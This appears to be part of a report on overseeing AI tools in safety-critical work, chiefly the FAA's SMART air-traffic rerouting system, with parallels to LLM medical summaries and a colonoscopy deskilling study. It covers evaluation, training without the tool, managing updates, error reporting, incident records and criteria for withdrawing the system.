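An engineer would start with the benchmarks the congressman asked for, dated before the launch. Officials say that testing, training and assessments took place before the expansion, but a list of activities does not show what result would have stopped the expansion.

In early results, the FAA says SMART helped to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, out of the more than 44,000 that the FAA handles, according to Eadicicco's *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?* (2025). Even if none of the 180 had caused a problem, the true rate of problems could be as high as 1.7%, by the calculation used earlier for trials without a failure. The uncertainty is probably greater because reroutes cluster around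 bad weather, so the 180 may come from only a few storms. On 4 November, 29 Delta flights in Atlanta accepted reroutes around weather, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

The savings also depend on an estimate of how the flight would have gone on its original route. If that estimate comes from SMART's own forecast, the tool is being evaluated partly against its own predictions. An engineer would want a comparison with similar flights that did not use SMART.

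Delta also says that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. Managers do sometimes refuse, then, but the figure doesn't show whether they refused the right ones. Reviewers who accepted good and bad recommendations at the same 86% rate would produce the same result. To find out, the FAA would have to examine all 58 afterwards, including the eight that managers rejected.

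Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights to divert from Reagan National. He said SMART could have helped planners find other routes. Engineers could test this by giving SMART only the data available that morning and asking traffic managers to plan with its forecast. They should repeat the test with storms that turned out to be harmless, because a tool that always predicts trouble would pass the first test.

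Finally, the engineer would ask for workload measurements from the sectors that receive rerouted flights and for a trial in which SMART fails on a busy day. The lawmakers asked which back-ups would keep traffic control reliable if SMART failed.

### Training that includes the model's failures

Training often covers only how to use the screens, but traffic managers also need to know when SMART's forecasts tend to be wrong. The best material is a collection of real days when the forecasts were wrong, mixed with many when they were right so that managers don't learn to reject everything. An instructor can show the forecast from 9 a.m., ask the class to accept or reject the reroutes, and then show the actual weather.

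People learning to use an LLM that summarises patients' records would study examples of omissions and wrong doses from the tool's own output. General teaching about hallucinations is not enough, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in the Qazi trial.

Speakers at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) preferred practical exercises to lectures. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, lets her students use LLMs for homework but takes off marks for false statements and wrong citations, which gives them a reason to check. A hospital can give staff a similar reason by letting them discover in an exercise that they have just prescribed penicillin to an allergic patient. It shouldn't punish staff who miss an error, because they would then hide their mistakes.

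Staff also need time to train before the launch. Some FAA staff reportedly had a few days' notice, which is barely enough to learn the screens. Training has to continue after the launch because new staff arrive and the model changes.

### Practice without the tool

The best-known evidence that routine use of AI may weaken a skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI tools at the end of 2021. The tools, which were not generative models, examined live video from inside the bowel and marked anything that looked like a polyp. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI. They compared examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction with those without AI in the three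 months after it.

The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
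| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If lost skill was the cause, about six in every hundred patients left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

The study does not prove that skill was the cause. The doctors examined different patients in the two periods, and the patients were not randomly assigned. The total number of examinations also rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The last row of the table supports this objection. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, which is odd if the tool helps and nothing else had changed.

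Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the marks on the screen. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, but the study did not follow them long enough to find out. The harm to patients would be the same in the meantime, but a hospital would respond to the two problems differently, since a habit may need only a reminder and a lost skill needs practice.

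Newer evidence concerns people who never acquire a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an LLM assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The study comes from Anthropic, which sells such assistants and had no obvious interest in this result. It tested learning over about an hour, so it provides little evidence about skills that develop over years, such as a nurse's, but it is a reason to let trainees work without the tool first.

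Scheduling regular work without the tool could help doctors keep their skills, but if the AI does find more adenomas, patients examined on those days get worse care. Doctors could instead practise on recorded videos in which experts have already marked every polyp. Hospitals could also measure skill faster with these recordings than in ordinary work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% in ordinary work, a hospital would need about 825 examinations before the change and 825 after it, which is too many for judging one doctor within a few months.

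With SMART, traffic managers could lose their skill at planning reroutes by hand. Once a week, they could write their own plan for a storm before opening the recommendations. This would keep them in practice, and the FAA would learn how often the tool's plan is better than theirs.

### Maintenance and updates

Cummings told the workshop that maintenance is a major and often overlooked risk of AI. Someone has to keep updating an AI system and cleaning and organising the new data. She also warned against assuming that a system built for one setting will work in another. Her example was Cruise, a company that expanded its self-driving car service in San Francisco without training the cars enough on articulated buses, which bend in the middle. One of the cars had hit a bus.

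The same warning applies to SMART's expansion. Good forecasts around Washington in early autumn are weak evidence that the system will forecast well during summer thunderstorms in Miami or snow in Denver. The FAA would need separate results for each region and season, which would take at least a year of operation.

Each update may introduce new errors, but the model's behaviour can also change without an update if its input data change. SMART depends on about 200 data streams, and their suppliers can alter a unit, a format or a delay. Assuming, for illustration, that each stream changes once every two years, there would be about two changes a week. Engineers therefore have to check the incoming data as well as the software.

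A network failure three days after SMART's national expansion, though unrelated to AI, shows the harm a poorly controlled change can do. On 13 November the FAA's communications network failed, leading to a nationwide ground stop (an order that keeps aircraft from taking off) that lasted nearly five hours. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) gives Bedford's account. A contractor's technician tried and failed to install new equipment in Arkansas on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the main fibre line that stopped him from configuring the router. He forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on the back-up copper line and shut down the network. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade to the circuit.

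The failed attempt in October was a warning that something was wrong with the line or the equipment. The back-up gave no protection because the change that failed on the main line disrupted it too. Engineers who update a model can make both mistakes. They may explain away a strange test result because the release is due, or install the new version on the main and back-up servers on the same night.

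A safer update of SMART would go through these steps:

1. The developer lists everything that will change, including data and settings, and tells the FAA.
2. Engineers run the new version on stored cases and look for answers that have become worse.
3. The new version runs beside the old one for some weeks, and only engineers see its forecasts.
4. One region starts to use it, while the old version stays ready to take over.
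5. Users learn what has changed before they see the new recommendations.

A medical manufacturer with a pre-agreed change plan will already have written down part of this. The third step works well for SMART because both versions can soon be checked against the actual weather. It takes more work for an LLM because experts have to read the summaries from both versions.

Users learn where a tool is weak and check those cases more carefully. If the old version was poor at predicting thunderstorms and the new one is poor at predicting fog, experienced users will keep checking the thunderstorm predictions. An update can therefore improve the model's average accuracy and still increase the number of errors that people miss.

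### Reporting wrong outputs

People who use a system every day find errors that testing missed, but the organisation learns of these errors only if users report them. David Bates of Harvard University told the workshop that medicine often relies on voluntary reporting, and that this reduces harm less than it should. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that people stay silent for reasons such as strict hierarchies and the fear of looking incompetent. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that a bonus for having no accidents also discourages people from reporting them.

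The allegation that the FAA retaliated against staff is a safety matter whether or not it is true, because a controller who believes it may not report a bad reroute. Lawmakers can ask for data about errors, but the data will be incomplete if staff are afraid to report them.

Reporting should also take very little time. If reporting a wrong summary means filling in a two-page form, a doctor will usually correct the mistake without reporting it. A button beside the summary could save the text, the patient's record and a timestamp, and the doctor could add a sentence later.

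Even a good reporting system misses most errors. Suppose users notice half of the wrong outputs and report one in five of those they notice. Ten reports would then mean about 100 wrong outputs. A fall in reports could mean that the model has improved or that people have stopped checking.

Some people harmed by an error never learn about it. New York City's chatbot for explaining the law to businesses gave answers that could have led them to violate the rights of employees and tenants. Aiha Nguyen, of the research institute Data & Society, noted that the employees and tenants would have had to know which law was being broken before they could complain. Similarly, a patient can't report that an allergy is missing from their summary without knowing about the omission. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of outputs every month, whether or not anyone has complained.

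### Investigating an incident

Within three weeks, Bedford could explain the November network failure as a series of physical events and decisions. An incident involving a learned component is harder to explain because no part is broken and no line of code contains the mistake. If the vendor has replaced the model, or the software gives different answers to the same input, investigators may not be able to reproduce the output.

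Suppose SMART predicts a storm will pass north of a busy sector, and managers accept its advice to send twelve flights through that sector. The storm turns south, the controller has too little room for the traffic, and two aircraft come too close to each other. Investigators would need at least five records.

| Record | What it would show in this case |
|---|---|
| The input, as the model received it | Whether the weather data were late or wrong |
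| The exact version of the model, with its settings | Whether an update had changed the forecast |
| The output | Whether the model gave any probability to the storm turning south |
| What the screen displayed, and when | Whether the managers could see that probability |
| What each person did, and when | Who reviewed the advice, for how long, and what they checked |

The model's output and the display need separate records because software often simplifies the output before showing it. The model might give a 30% chance that a storm will turn south, while the screen shows a single line passing to the north. The display would then be misleading even though the forecast was reasonable, and retraining the model would not help.

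The time of each event also matters in the record. Cummings described a case in which people could oversee self-driving vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. If the record shows only that a manager clicked "accept", investigators may blame the manager for a decision that nobody had time to check. The controllers and pilots who fear being blamed for a machine's errors have good reason to want the full record.

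A single incident cannot show that a forecast was bad. To check the model's calibration, investigators have to find every time it gave a similar forecast and count how often the storm turned. The organisation must therefore keep records from uneventful days too, which is expensive with 200 streams of data. It could keep everything for a few months, and after that only the incidents and a random sample of the rest.

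For an LLM, the input includes the whole conversation, any documents the software added and the vendor's hidden instructions. In the tests by Cooper and colleagues, changing the date alone in those instructions altered the answers. A hospital that rents its model may be unable to obtain the full input after an accident unless its contract requires the vendor to keep it.

Recording what people do can also change how they work. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University told the workshop about surgical students whose training system recorded their mistakes. They were so afraid of making one that they performed unnaturally. Staff are more likely to accept a detailed record if managers may use it only to investigate safety, not to rate individuals.

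### Deciding when to withdraw the system

Before launch, an organisation should write down what would make it restrict a system or switch it off. For SMART, the reasons might include forecasts that are worse than the old system's in certain weather, reroutes that repeatedly overload a sector, or an unapproved update. If a problem arose in one region, the FAA could withdraw the tool there and keep it elsewhere.

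The limits have to allow for chance. Suppose experts check 100 recommendations a week and expect two to be bad. They would find six or more by luck in only about 1.5% of weeks, so finding that many is a good reason to act. But with weekly checks, it would still happen by luck almost once a year, so a sensible first response is to check more recommendations and tell users to be careful. A single error that could have killed someone should lead to immediate suspension of the system, without any calculation.

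The longer a system is in use, the harder it is to withdraw. When lawmakers wrote to the FAA on 9 October, SMART had been running for 18 days, and traffic managers could easily have returned to their earlier methods. After several years, airlines may have built their schedules around its forecasts, and many managers may never have planned a difficult day without it. Switching it off could then be more dangerous than leaving it on with a known fault.

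The organisation can make sure it is still able to withdraw the system by practising working without it. The FAA could switch SMART off in one region for a quiet day every few months, then for a busy day, and measure delays and controllers' workload. If staff can't manage a planned day without the tool, they won't cope with an unexpected outage, and the FAA would have to restore their skills or provide an independent back-up before relying on SMART any further.
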